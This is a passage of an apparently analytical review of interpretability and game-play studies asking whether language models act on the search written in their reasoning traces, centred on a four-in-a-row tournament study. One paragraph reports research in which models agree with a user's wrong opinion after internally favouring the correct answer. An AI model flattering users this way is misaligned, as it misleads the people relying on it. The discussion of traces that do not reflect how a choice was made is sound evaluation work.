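where *h*ₘ is the residual stream after layer *m*, each Δ is what a later layer adds, and *w*ₜ is the direction in the activations that favours token *t*. If token A leads token B after layer *m*, B still wins whenever

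(*w*_B − *w*_A) · (Δₘ₊₁ + … + Δ_L) > (*w*_A − *w*_B) · *h*ₘ.

The later layers do not have to erase A. They only have to add enough in favour of B.

Lombardo and colleagues found that what a layer adds is nearly at right angles to what the stream already contains. Layers therefore mostly add new content instead of cancelling the old, which fits the idea that early signals persist. But the additions grew through the network and became up to ten times larger in the final stage. A larger later signal can therefore override an early decision even if the early signal remains intact.

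### When models settle on an answer

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) looked for the layer where a model commits to an answer, but did not try to change that answer. They gave four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. They used the logit lens to rank the options at every layer and looked for the layer where the model's eventual answer made its largest jump up the ranking. This jump usually came 56% of the way through Llama, 63% through Mistral, 69% through Qwen and 80% through Granite. Before the jump, accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

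They call this the hard decision layer, but in some models the decision was not very firm. Qwen's accuracy on one test of common sense barely changed after the jump, from 87% to 86%. Llama's rose from 63% to 80% on the same test and fell from 41% to 32% on a set of graduate-level questions. Its later layers must therefore have changed at least 17% of its answers on the first test and 9% on the second. Every model also has such a layer by definition, since some jump must be the largest.

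A sudden jump may be partly due to the logit lens itself, which applies the model's output step to activations that may not yet be in the right format. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in some models the top reading in more than half the layers was often just the input token, and warned against treating the readings as a record of a model updating its beliefs. With their trained translation, Lombardo and colleagues could detect the eventual token much earlier than with the logit lens. An apparent decision may therefore be an existing preference that has only just become readable.

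Different measurements can also place the same choice at different layers. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) studies cases where a model silently picks one side of a question. Across 30 items, a preference between the two answers appeared at a median layer of 4.5, while a separate internal marker of the choice appeared at layer 11. The early preference may already be the decision, which the marker only registers, or it may be provisional, with the model committing later.

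Gupta and colleagues also used a trained translation, and found much more change across the layers than the word "commitment" suggests. On multiple-choice questions, the four options rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the network, but the leading option kept switching in the second half. On ordinary text, roughly 80% of the common words that ranked first after the first layer no longer ranked first by the end of the network.

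Most of those replacements are not backtracking. The first layer's top predictions are words such as "the" or "of", which are good guesses before the network has processed much of the context. The model can replace them as it processes more context without having evaluated and rejected them. The switching between multiple-choice options is closer to reconsideration, but the readings do not show why one option overtakes another.

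### Late layers that change the answer

The clearest late reversals come from chess, where Leela's last layers replaced winning moves that earlier layers had preferred. Something similar happens when language models count letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, including Gemma 2 2B, on how often a letter occurs in a word. The answer was always one, two or three, and the models did little better than guessing. Yet in most layers, a probe at the end of the word could read the right count with more than 80% accuracy.

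When the models answered wrongly, their last layers widened the wrong answer's lead over the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answered "1", the final layer raised the probability of that answer by about 30% on average. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions behaved similarly.

Datta and colleagues describe this as the suppression of a correct answer that the model had already computed. The measurements support suppression better than a reversal, because the model may have contained the count without ever being about to give it. The count was easiest to read at the word itself and harder to read at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. The researchers also tracked the gap between the two answers, which can widen even if the right one was never ahead.

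Agreement with a mistaken user raises the same difficulty. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports results on 200 prompts per model in which the user stated a wrong opinion. In an instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 2B, the difference in log odds between two opposite answers peaked at 20.1, about three-quarters of the way through the network, and then fell by more than half. The gap was still positive on average at the end, so the later layers weakened a preference without reversing it overall, although the paper interprets the decline as the model working out the correct answer and then overriding it. Mistral 7B showed a similar decline, while in Llama 3.1 70B the gap peaked only in the final layer.

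Together with the changes in Llama's multiple-choice answers, these results make it unlikely that early preferences are generally irreversible. But they are not examples of search. A pass that backtracks rejects a candidate because of something it has computed about that candidate, as the Sokoban networks do when a route runs into an obstacle. In letter counting, the late layers instead push the model towards a stock answer. No experiment described here shows a language model detecting a fault in its own candidate and replacing it for that reason within a single pass.

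### Revision after a token is written

Even a decision that no later layer can reverse fixes only one token. If Gemma ends a line with "around", it can then write that the word does not rhyme and try another. How much a model can backtrack in written reasoning therefore depends on how many tokens it may produce, not on how many layers follow the one where the first candidate appears.

A plan for a later word, such as Claude's "rabbit", lasts longer because the activations that store it stay fixed at their position and every later pass can read them. The model can still abandon the plan, but only if later passes stop relying on those activations or new information outweighs them. Jacopin's experiments do not test this, because they cover only the next word.

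Jacopin suggests that early commitment matters for safety because a model that commits early is harder to redirect than one that forms its decision across all its layers. This applies most directly when a model answers without reasoning first, as with a bare yes or no. A model that reasons in writing has many chances to change its answer, although it may also settle on one early in its trace and write the rest without reconsidering. A sentence that rejects one option for another is evidence of revision only if the alternatives in the text affect the model's final choice.

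## Predicting moves from the search written in a trace

To find out whether the alternatives in a trace affect the final choice, Chen and colleagues had language models play four-in-a-row. They turned each trace into a search tree and tested which parts of the tree best predicted the move that followed.

### From text to tree

The board has four rows and nine columns. Twenty-seven entrants each played four games against every other entrant, for a total of 1,404 games. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took part, but users could see only summaries of such commercial models' reasoning. The analysis therefore covers the 14 entrants with readable traces, mostly open models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM families. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B counts as two of the 14 because it played at both medium and high reasoning effort. The 14 entrants produced 9,696 traces.

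GPT-5 then read each trace and listed the moves the player had considered in a tree, placing each move under the one it would follow. Suppose the player proposes the cell (2,4), mentions that the opponent could reply at (1,3) or (2,2), and briefly considers (0,3) instead. The tree then has two candidate moves, (2,4) and (0,3), with two replies under (2,4). GPT-5 had instructions to leave out any move that the trace did not name.

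A program that collects coordinates from a trace overcounts the moves a model considers, because models also name cells when they describe the board. When Chen and colleagues tried one, it found 18.1 coordinates per trace, while a human reader counted only 6.3 as moves under consideration.

To check GPT-5's work, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand, ten from each entrant. The researchers compared the two sets of trees with a measure from *ReJump* (2025), a method for turning written reasoning into trees:

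similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one tree into the other) / (nodes in the larger tree).

The average score was 0.956, where 1 means identical trees. GPT-5 reproduced the tree exactly in 75% of traces, and in the rest its tree typically differed by a single node.

An extractor that missed deep moves would make the models look more short-sighted than they are, but the totals at each depth were almost the same:

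| Depth | Moves found by GPT-5 | Moves found by the human reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the player's own candidates) | 796 | 800 |
| 2 (the opponent's replies) | 187 | 186 |
| 3 or more | 158 | 164 |

GPT-5 was less accurate about individual deep moves, recovering 97% of the human reader's moves at depth one but 84% at depth four. Random errors of this kind would make deep moves look less useful for predicting choices, though probably not by much.

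### Broad but shallow search

The table also shows that little of the written search goes beyond the first move. An average trace in this sample contained nearly six candidate moves but only one or two opponent replies. Even if each of the 187 replies answered a different candidate, at least three-quarters of the 796 candidates had no reply in the traces.

Across the tournament, the deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.00, which means the traces included no replies, to 3.48.

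Models that wrote larger trees won more often, both overall and within families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. GPT-OSS-120B also searched more and won more at high effort than at medium effort. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that search improves play, since the network was the same at both effort levels. It is good evidence that more reasoning improves play, but the larger tree may not explain the whole improvement, because higher effort also lengthens the parts of the trace where the model reads the board and checks for threats.

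They then predicted each model's win rate from both its average depth and its average breadth with a linear regression. Breadth had a coefficient of 0.075 (*p* = 0.0025) and depth a coefficient of −0.015 (*p* = 0.82). The *p*-value is the probability of a coefficient at least that far from zero if the measure had no real relationship with winning. Among models that considered the same number of candidates, those that looked further ahead did not win detectably more often.

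Depth may still be useful. The regression has at most 14 data points, and the models that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, so the two effects are hard to separate. Most models also searched so little beyond the first reply that the tournament is weak evidence of what a consistently deep search would achieve.

### How deeply people search

Chen and colleagues contrast the 1.78 plies with four to six plies for human players. The human figure comes from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), in which people played the same game on the same size of board. Van Opheusden and colleagues had no transcript of the players' thinking, so they inferred planning depth from the moves.

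The researchers wrote a program that chooses moves by searching, and adjusted its settings until its choices resembled a particular person's. The program scores the position after each legal move and drops the moves that look much worse than the best. It then extends whichever line currently looks best for both players, updates the scores by minimax and repeats. After each round, it stops with a fixed probability. To imitate human mistakes, it adds noise to the scores and randomly overlooks some patterns on the board. For 40 people playing one another, the program predicted 41% of the moves that had not been used to adjust its settings, far more than random guessing would.

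In this work, planning depth is the length of the best line in the program's tree, averaged over 5,482 positions. It depends mainly on the stopping probability. The human figure is therefore an estimate from a fitted program, while the figure for language models is a count of moves in a text. A person can plan four plies without putting any of it into words, and a language model might likewise assess a reply within a forward pass without writing it down.

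The two measures also use different lines. For language models, Chen and colleagues measured the deepest line in the tree, which is always at least as long as the best line. This difference can only raise the language models' figure, so it cannot explain why that figure is lower.

Van Opheusden and colleagues are cautious about the size of their estimate, four to six plies, because it is more than players reported and more than earlier studies had found. Because the program stops at random, it often keeps searching after its choice has settled. When they made it stop once further search was unlikely to change the move, the estimated depth fell. The later moves in its lines are also less definite than the first few, since the noise in the scores adds up along a line.

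The estimated depth seems to reflect actual planning. People looked more at the squares on the program's best line, an effect detectable for moves up to seven plies ahead. Estimated depth also increased when players had more time, and it rose by about a quarter of a ply per session over five sessions of practice.

Players gained about 90 rating points between the first and last sessions. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Chen and colleagues describe human performance as driven mainly by deep search, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

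Beginners may not search deeply. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, had 302 people play tic-tac-toe and a selection of 40 unfamiliar board games, each game only once. A rule that looked one move ahead predicted their choices better than a program that searched about five plies deep, and it was the best explanation in 37 of the 41 games. The deeper program also scored positions differently, so depth may not account for the whole gap. Deeper versions came closer to matching people late in a game.

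A myopic rule can therefore fit both people and language models. Language models were trained on text about many similar games, but most have probably had little practice at four-in-a-row on this board, so it is unclear whether to compare them with practised players or beginners.

### Four rules for choosing a move

Since the traces supply the trees, Chen and colleagues did not have to infer them. They could take each tree as given and ask how the player got from the tree to a move. They compared four rules, all of which score positions with a formula adapted from the human program:

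*h*(*s*) = *w*₀ [*c*(own) − *c*(opponent)] + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ [*C* *n*ᵢ(own) − *n*ᵢ(opponent)].

Here *s* is a position, and *c* measures how close a player's pieces are to the centre of the board. Each *n*ᵢ counts how often one of four patterns occurs: two adjacent pieces, two pieces with a gap, three in a line and four in a line. An incomplete line counts only if the opponent has not blocked it. The weights *w* determine how much each feature matters. If *C* is greater than 1, the player gives more weight to its own lines than to the opponent's.

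The myopic rule gives each candidate the score *h* of the position right after that move. It ignores everything the trace contains about replies.

The full-tree rule applies *h* only at the end of each line in the trace, then carries the scores back by minimax. A candidate with replies gets the score of the reply that is worst for the player, and a candidate without replies keeps its own *h*.

The discount rule lies between these two. At each position where the opponent is to move, it computes

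*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ) *h*(*s*) + γ min *V*(*s*′),

where *s*′ ranges over the positions after the replies in the trace. Where the player is to move, the rule takes the maximum instead. The discount γ runs from 0, which gives the myopic rule, to 1, which gives the full-tree rule.

The no-tree rule ignores the trace entirely and applies *h* to the position after every legal move.

To turn scores into predictions, all four rules use a softmax, which gives better moves higher probabilities without ruling out worse ones:

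P(*m*) = exp(*V*(*m*)) / Σ exp(*V*(*k*)),

where the sum runs over all the moves *k* that the rule considers.

Suppose a trace includes two moves, A and B, with *h*(A) = 2 and *h*(B) = 1. It also includes two replies to A, which lead to positions worth −3 and 1, and two replies to B, which lead to positions worth 0.5 and 1.5. A looks better at first, but the opponent has a strong reply to it, which leads to the position worth −3.

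| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Full-tree | −3 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Discount with γ = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

The no-tree rule would make the same prediction as the myopic rule if A and B were the only legal moves. If there were a third legal move, worth 1.5, that did not appear in the trace, the no-tree rule would include it, and the probability of A would fall to 0.51.

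The researchers fitted the weights separately for each language model and each rule, choosing the values that made the actual moves most probable. They measured misfit by the negative log-likelihood, −ln P(move played), averaged over all turns. If the model in the example plays A, the misfit for that turn is 0.31 under the myopic rule and 3.53 under the full-tree rule. If it plays B, the values are 1.31 and 0.03. Over hundreds of turns, the rule closer to how the model chooses should have the lower average misfit.

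They used only turns on which the model considered at least two candidate moves in its trace, including the one it played. Llama 3.3 70B had fewer than 20 such turns, so they dropped it, leaving 13 models.

### The myopic rule fits best

The myopic rule fitted all 13 models better than the full-tree rule and predicted more of their moves correctly. On 1,236 turns, only the myopic rule predicted the model's move, compared with 512 turns for the full-tree rule. The myopic rule's advantage was larger for models that searched further ahead in their traces. The discount fitted to the data was near zero for every model.

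The 512 turns still make up 29% of the turns on which exactly one of the two rules was right. On some of them, the model may have acted on a reply it had written about, while on others the full-tree rule may have been right by luck. The total does not show how many turns were of each kind.

Rules that used the tree also predicted moves better than the no-tree rule. The procedure guarantees part of this advantage, which weakens it as evidence that the models used their written search. The researchers excluded turns on which the tree lacked the chosen move, and told GPT-5 to count the final choice as a candidate even if the trace named it only in its conclusion. A random guess among six candidates that include the chosen move is right a sixth of the time, compared with a thirtieth for a random guess among 30 legal moves.

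Knowing the candidate moves improved predictions most for models that considered few of them. Chen and colleagues infer that the decisive step for these models is proposing candidates, not comparing them. This may be right, and it would fit the link between breadth and winning, but a short list that always contains the chosen move makes prediction easier regardless of how the model produced it.

Two further checks support the main comparison. The first, called model recovery, tests whether the fitting procedure could have detected the full-tree rule if the models had been using it. The researchers used each rule to generate simulated moves from the models' real trees, then fitted both rules to those moves. For 12 of the 13 models, the procedure identified the correct rule whichever one had generated the moves. The exception was Kimi-K2-Instruct, which had the smallest sample (211 turns).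 For that model, the procedure failed to identify moves generated by the myopic rule.

The myopic result is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the fitting procedure. But the check covers only choices that follow one of the two rules exactly, so it does not show what result the procedure would give for a model that uses deep search in some other way.

The second check tests whether the result depends on the scoring formula. The formula's patterns come from research on people, and if they score distant positions badly, deep search will look useless even in a model that relies on it. The researchers therefore replaced the patterns with 14 generic counts. Each is the number of sets of four cells in a line that contain a particular mix of pieces, such as two of the player's own and one of the opponent's. The myopic rule still fitted every model better than the full-tree rule, and it predicted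 more moves correctly for 12 of the 13 models.

With the new features, the discount fell to zero for ten models but stayed above zero for three. It was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. Chen and colleagues take these low values to mean that deeper information received little weight.

In the worked example, though, a discount of 0.21 lowers the probability of A from 0.73 to 0.51, and a discount of 0.44 lowers it to 0.27, which reverses the preference. A position's influence shrinks quickly with depth because each further ply multiplies it by the discount. At 0.44, a position three plies ahead has a weight of about 0.19. So all three models may give real weight to an opponent's reply, even if they give little to anything beyond it. The estimates also depend on the choice of features, so the zeros for the other models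 may not be exact.

### What the myopic rule leaves open

A model that fits the myopic rule may still account for what its opponent can do. In the earlier example, White can block Black's open three without considering any reply, so a large negative weight on opposing threes can substitute for a one-reply search.

A trace might state that "Black would then win at the end of the line", and the model might choose the block because of that sentence. The myopic rule would still predict the block. Only positions where a reply matters for a reason the patterns don't cover, such as creating two threats at once, can separate the two explanations.

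The full-tree rule is also at a disadvantage for a reason that has little to do with whether models look ahead. Suppose moves A and B would each create an open three, and each scores 2. The trace includes the opponent's forced block of A, which leaves a position worth 0, but includes no reply to B. Under the full-tree rule, A is now worth 0 and B is still worth 2, so the probability of A is only 0.12. But the opponent would obviously block B too. If the model plays A, perhaps because it has examined A more carefully, the full-tree rule incurs a large penalty.

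This may happen often, because at least three-quarters of candidates in the validation sample had no replies. Models probably write most about the moves they are likely to play, and minimax over the replies can then score those moves lower than the ones they write little about. The myopic rule avoids this problem because it scores every candidate at the same point, right after the player's own move.

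The human program has two safeguards against this. If a reply lowers the value of A, the program examines the replies to B. It also applies the factor *C* to the patterns of whichever player is about to move, because that player can win at once with an open three, while the other player's open three can still be blocked. In the version Chen and colleagues define for language models, *C* always applies to the model's own patterns. The generic features also have the same weights whoever is to move, so the second check does not remove the difficulty.

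The contrast with people has a similar weakness. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that their program predicted human moves better with its search than without it. But they had fitted the amount of search to those moves, whereas a language model's tree comes only from what the model wrote. Nobody has shown that trees transcribed from people thinking aloud would predict human moves better than a myopic rule does. A fairer test could fit the same program to language models' moves without using their traces, or extract trees from people's spoken reasoning in the same way as from the traces.

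There is even less evidence about how a model uses the long lines it writes, such as those of five or six plies. Only 14% of the moves that GPT-5 extracted from the validation traces were at depth three or more, so the comparison mostly concerns the opponent's first reply.

Models might also use replies in ways that are neither myopic nor minimax. They could average the outcomes, as one of the alternative programs for human players does. In the worked example, averaging would make A worth −1 and B worth 1, and the probability of A would be 0.12, four times as high as under the full-tree rule. Or models could use deep text only to reject candidates when a line ends in a forced loss, and otherwise rely on their initial evaluations. This would affect few turns, but those turns might decide games. None of the four rules represents either possibility, and the discount rule can only scale minimax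 up or down.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the 14 with readable traces did not include the strongest commercial ones. Language models have since become better at games. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top chess ratings in Game Arena, with a significant gain over the Gemini 2.5 generation. A stronger player may search further or just judge positions better, so we can't tell from ratings whether newer models make more use of the replies they write about.

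Despite these objections, for this game and these models, a score for the position right after each candidate move predicts the choice better than minimax over the written tree does. This shows that the tree in a trace is not a reliable record of how the model weighed its options, but it does not establish the broader claim that language models do not act on deep lookahead.

### Why a model might ignore its own search

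Chen and colleagues suggest three explanations, which could all be true. The first is that attention may not reliably perform the operations needed to use a search tree, even if every sentence in the trace is correct. The model has to find the end of each line, compare the replies, and carry the result back to the right candidate. In a long trace, the relevant sentences may be thousands of tokens apart.

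The second is that models may have learned to look for obvious threats instead of comparing the positions at the ends of lines. This would produce much the same moves as the myopic rule with its threat patterns. It may also be a good strategy on a small board where open threes decide most games.

The third explanation is that models have learned not to rely on their own predictions. If a model often mispredicts the position several moves ahead, relying on that prediction could make its choice worse. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) built agents that learned how large their prediction errors tended to become around a given situation and planned only as far ahead as those errors allowed. These agents learned more efficiently than both agents that always relied on their predictions and agents that did not plan.

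Independent evidence suggests that language models simulate badly. *ChessArena* (2025) found that models of about the same generation played well below Maia-1100, a chess engine that imitates amateur players. Several made illegal moves more than 5% of the time, even when given a list of the legal moves.

Newer models have trouble outside games too. *CTE-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could predict a program's responses to a series of commands when each response depended on what had happened before. The models, which included later members of the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families, had to build on their own earlier predictions. In the median case, the first error came at the second or third response. No model predicted the first ten responses correctly in more than 9.8% of cases.

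Distrust explains ignoring distant moves better than it explains ignoring the first reply. In four-in-a-row, a model only has to add two pieces to the board to work out the position after a reply, so errors have little chance to build up. A missing reply is a more likely source of error at that depth. If the trace in the worked example had mentioned only the reply worth 1, minimax would have valued A at 1 instead of −3. Since the traces usually name very few of the possible replies, there would be some reason to distrust the written tree even if the model worked out every position correctly.

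An experiment could help separate these explanations by inserting an accurate board and a complete list of the opponent's winning replies after each candidate move. If the model had been giving little weight to its own simulation, it should start to act on the replies. If the difficulty lies in carrying values back through a long text, the accurate boards should help much less.

Chen and colleagues propose training models with a reward for using their deep lookahead, since longer traces alone may add text that has no effect on the choice. But if models ignore deep lines because those lines are often wrong, this reward could make them play worse until their simulations improve. The proposal also assumes that the deeper text has no effect. A fitted rule can't establish this, so the researchers also deleted parts of the traces and had a model choose again.

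## Deleting deep and shallow parts of a trace

Chen and colleagues tested whether the written search causes the choice of move. They deleted some of the text from finished traces by three of the language models, returned the rest to the model that wrote it, and checked whether it still played the same move.

### Labelling the paragraphs

The researchers split each trace at its blank lines and gave the numbered paragraphs to another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, along with the candidate moves from the search tree. Claude labelled each paragraph by its role: reading the board and looking for threats before any candidate comes up, proposing a candidate, analysing it, giving a verdict on it, comparing several candidates, or announcing the final choice. General remarks such as "Let me think" had their own label.

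Claude also recorded which candidate each paragraph belonged to. The paragraphs about one candidate form a branch. Claude then listed every future move each paragraph mentioned, along with the move's depth. It did not count cells named only to describe the current board. For example, "Black has pieces at (0,3) and (1,4)" has no depth, while "If I play (2,4), Black blocks at (2,5)" contains one move at depth one and one at depth two.

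### Editing the trace and asking for a move

In every version of the test, the researchers deleted the paragraphs that stated the final choice, because a model that can read "I'll play (3,4)" only has to copy the move. In the most drastic version, they also deleted the whole branch for the chosen move and any comparison that mentioned it.

In one version, they then put back the paragraphs that mention only first moves, which they call depth-1 paragraphs. In another, they also put back the paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies. As a control, they made the same edits to the largest branch for a move that the model had considered but not played. They discarded any edit that removed more than 85% of a trace.

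The researchers rebuilt the original prompt, then added the marker that opens the model's thinking, the edited trace and the marker that closes the thinking. The model then had to choose a move as if the edited text were its own finished reasoning. It had at most 64 tokens for its answer, which left almost no room to reason further. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so the software always picked the most probable token instead of sampling at random.

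### How often the move changed

Each cell gives the share of turns on which the move changed, for the three models in the same order.

| Text deleted | Edits to the chosen branch | Edits to the largest unchosen branch |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Same, but with depth-1 paragraphs restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Same, but with depth-1 and reply-only paragraphs restored | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

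Deleting only the statement of the final decision changed between 0.0% and 2.1% of moves. The models therefore did not need that statement, probably because earlier paragraphs had already made the choice clear. These rates also show how often moves change when researchers rerun an almost complete trace, so rerunning alone does not explain rates well above 2%.

Also deleting the chosen branch, which contains the text about the model's original move, led the model to play a different move on a third to three-fifths of turns. This is the clearest evidence that the trace affected the model's choice on those turns, rather than merely following a decision made before writing began.

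Deleting an unchosen branch is the control, because any large cut might confuse a model. It changed almost no moves, which suggests that the size of the cut does not explain the effect of deleting the chosen branch. The control is imperfect, though, because deleting the chosen branch can remove every mention of the chosen move. A model that reads a discussion of two other moves may then pick one of them simply because they are the ones listed. Some of the 32% to 60% may therefore come from losing the name of the move rather than the analysis of it.

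The next comparison tests whether shallow text is enough to bring back the original move. It nearly is, since restoring the depth-1 paragraphs removed 87% to 94% of the effect of deleting the branch. The last comparison tests whether text about replies adds anything once the shallow text is in place. Adding it lowered the change rate by 0.4 points in two models and 2.1 in the third, which Chen and colleagues treat as no difference. The percentages all seem to be based on roughly 240 turns, so 2.1 points would be about five turns.

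Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallowest evaluation of each candidate drives the choice and that deeper lookahead has a negligible causal effect. The first claim is well supported if "evaluation" includes any sentence that names only the candidate. Whether the second claim is well supported depends on what "effect" means.

### Direct and total effects

A passage in a trace can influence the final move directly, if the model draws on it when choosing, or indirectly, if it changes what the model writes next and that later text changes the choice. Deleting the passage from a finished trace tests only the direct influence, because the later text stays the same.

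Let *D* be a passage of deep text, *S* the text that the model wrote after it, and P(*m* | …) the probability that the model plays its original move *m*. Let *S*′ be the text that the model would have written if *D* had not been there. Then

direct effect = P(*m* | *D*, *S*) − P(*m* | no *D*, *S*),

total effect = P(*m* | *D*, *S*) − P(*m* | no *D*, *S*′).

The difference between them is the effect that runs through the later text:

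indirect effect = P(*m* | no *D*, *S*) − P(*m* | no *D*, *S*′).

A model could write many different continuations after a deletion, so *S*′ stands for an average over them. Chen and colleagues kept *S* fixed, apart from the parts they deleted, and closed the thinking before the model could write anything new, so they measured something close to the direct effect.

### When a verdict replaces the line behind it

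The two effects can differ enormously. Suppose White writes the following trace, which is invented for illustration:

| Paragraph | Text | Role | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "(2,4) would give me three in a row." | Proposes (2,4) | 1 |
| 2 | "Black blocks at (2,5), which threatens to win at both (3,4) and (3,6). I can only stop one." | Analyses (2,4) | 2 and deeper |
| 3 | "So (2,4) is bad." | Verdict on (2,4) | 1 |
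| 4 | "(3,4) is slower but safe." | Proposes (3,4) | 1 |
| 5 | "I'll play (3,4)." | Final decision | Always deleted |

The second paragraph is real lookahead. White rejects its attractive move because the move forces a reply that creates two threats at once. If we delete paragraphs 2 and 5, the model still reads that (2,4) is bad and that (3,4) is safe, so it plays (3,4) as before, even though paragraph 2 produced the verdict.

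As an invented example, suppose White plays (3,4) with probability 0.95 when the first four paragraphs are in place and 0.94 when the second is missing. But without the second paragraph, White might never have written the third. If it had continued from paragraph 1 without noticing Black's reply, it might have played (3,4) with probability only 0.30. The direct effect of the deep line is then 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01, and its total effect is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65.

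The experiment's labelling rules allow text labelled shallow to contain the results of deeper analysis. Claude's instructions define a verdict as a local judgement that closes a branch, such as a statement that a move looks strong or weak. If a verdict paragraph names only the candidate move, it counts as depth 1, and the researchers restore it with the other shallow text. Under the written rule, they would also restore a comparison that names only candidate moves, even if it declares one of them the best. According to the appendix, a model with only the depth-1 paragraphs restored "retains information about how the opponent can respond".

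The control column applies to a refuted move like (2,4), because Black's reply is in the branch of a move that White did not play. With only the shallow text of an unchosen branch left, the models changed their move on 2.1%, 0.0% and 1.7% of turns. If the models had been using the refutations to make their final choice, some should have gone back to the refuted move. These low rates are good evidence against a large direct effect of refutations in the branches tested, but they don't show where the verdicts came from.

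With the labels, the researchers could easily restore the shallow paragraphs that propose a candidate but leave out the verdicts and comparisons. If the models still chose the original move on about 96% of turns, verdicts could not explain the main result. If the change rate rose towards the rate seen when a branch is deleted, the models would be relying on their written conclusions, and the remaining question would be how they reached them.

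### Whether the fitted rules close the gap

Chen and colleagues could reasonably reply that if deep lines shaped the verdicts and the verdicts shaped the moves, the moves should reflect what the deep lines found. The full-tree rule should then predict moves better than the myopic rule, but it doesn't. This argument covers the deep lines' total effect, whether direct or through the verdicts, because the rules are fitted only to the tree and the final move. In the invented example, White's choice of (3,4) would be evidence for the full-tree rule whether White acted on the deep line or on the verdict.

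The two halves of the study are stronger evidence together than either is alone. The deletions make a large direct effect of deep text unlikely, and the fits make it unlikely that models generally carry deep values back to the first move by minimax. Deep text could still work through verdicts, but the moves don't appear to reflect that, and a defense of this explanation would have to say why.

The reply is weaker when a model uses deep text only occasionally or in some way other than minimax. The myopic rule fits best on average, but only the full-tree rule was right on 512 turns, which are at least 5% of the turns compared. Even if deep text determined half of those moves, the myopic rule could still fit best overall.

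The deletion results are compatible with about the same amount of lookahead. With only shallow text restored to the chosen branch, the change rate was 2.0 to 2.8 points higher than in the control. If deep text had directly decided half of those 512 moves, deleting it would have changed around 3% of moves, or somewhat more, depending on how many turns qualified. The comparison is rough because the three models may differ from the average, but a change of a few percent is about what one would expect if lookahead mattered on a small number of turns.

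Some evidence from other tasks suggests that models gain little from their written search. Kang, Teh and Lee (2026), in *LinTree*, studied block stacking, grid navigation and Sokoban. They describe a trace as a search tree written out in a line, which could give a model an advantage over conventional search because the model can draw on everything it has tried so far. But access to the written history alone did not reliably outperform a heuristic that used only the current state. This fits the myopic account, although it concerns success at puzzles without an opponent and does not show which sentences a model used.

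Chen and colleagues also suggest why models might keep writing text that has no effect. Thinking ahead takes effort for people, so they tend to stop when it no longer helps them decide. Language models are poor at matching computation to the problem, and they are under no pressure to cut deliberation that does not inform the choice. This explanation is plausible, but it is needed only if the total effect of deep text is small. A line that leads to a verdict has affected the choice, even if it could be deleted afterwards without loss.

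### Other limits of the test

The order in which the researchers restored the text also affects how to read the results. They restored the shallow paragraphs first and then added the paragraphs about replies. If a shallow verdict and a deep line were each enough for the model to play its original move, whichever was restored first would bring back the move, and the other would seem to add nothing. By the time the replies were added, only 2.5 to 4.5 points were left to recover. Restoring the deep paragraphs without the shallow ones would show whether deep text can bring back the move by itself.

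The last row of the results also covers much less deep text than its description suggests. Chen and colleagues describe adding "deeper paragraphs", but the rule restores only paragraphs in which every move is an opponent's reply. A paragraph such as "If I play (2,4), Black blocks at (2,5)" stays deleted because it mentions moves at two depths. Any paragraph that continues to the model's next move also stays deleted. A line of play written out in one paragraph will nearly always mix depths, so the row tests lists of possible replies more than it tests long lines.

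This matters less for the row above it, which is better evidence that deep text has little direct effect. With only the depth-1 paragraphs restored, all the deep and mixed paragraphs in the chosen branch were missing, and the models still played their original move at least 95.5% of the time. Mixed paragraphs also contain shallow text, so some of the shallow analysis was missing too.

The model might also recompute what the researchers deleted. The board is still in the prompt, and the paragraphs that scan it for threats stay in the trace unless Claude assigned them to the branch. If the deleted text pointed out that Black could win with one more piece, the model might detect this again as it produced its move. The deletion would then seem to have no effect, even if the model would normally have relied on the text. This may explain why the models kept their original move on 40% to 68% of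 turns after losing the whole branch, although they could also have reached that move by elimination.

How much a model can recompute depends on how far it can look ahead without writing. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed the activations of models reasoning through a range of tasks, and found that they mostly went step by step, planning only a short way ahead. If that holds for these models, they could recover a single obvious reply but probably not a line of four plies. Recomputation therefore explains the weak effect of deleting short replies better than it explains the weak effect of deleting long lines. However, probes are weak evidence of what a model cannot do, and newer models can solve much more without written working. Deleting the entire trace would show how often each model finds the same move from the board alone.

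Edited text is also unlike what the model would normally write. A trace may refer to "the other threat" after the edit has removed the paragraph that described it, or stop abruptly after rejecting a candidate. The low change rates in the control suggest that such gaps do little harm when they concern a rejected move. Gaps around the chosen move could do more harm because the model has to decide at once, whereas in normal use it might analyse the move again and repair the argument. Resampling, which lets the model rewrite the rest of the trace, avoids this problem.

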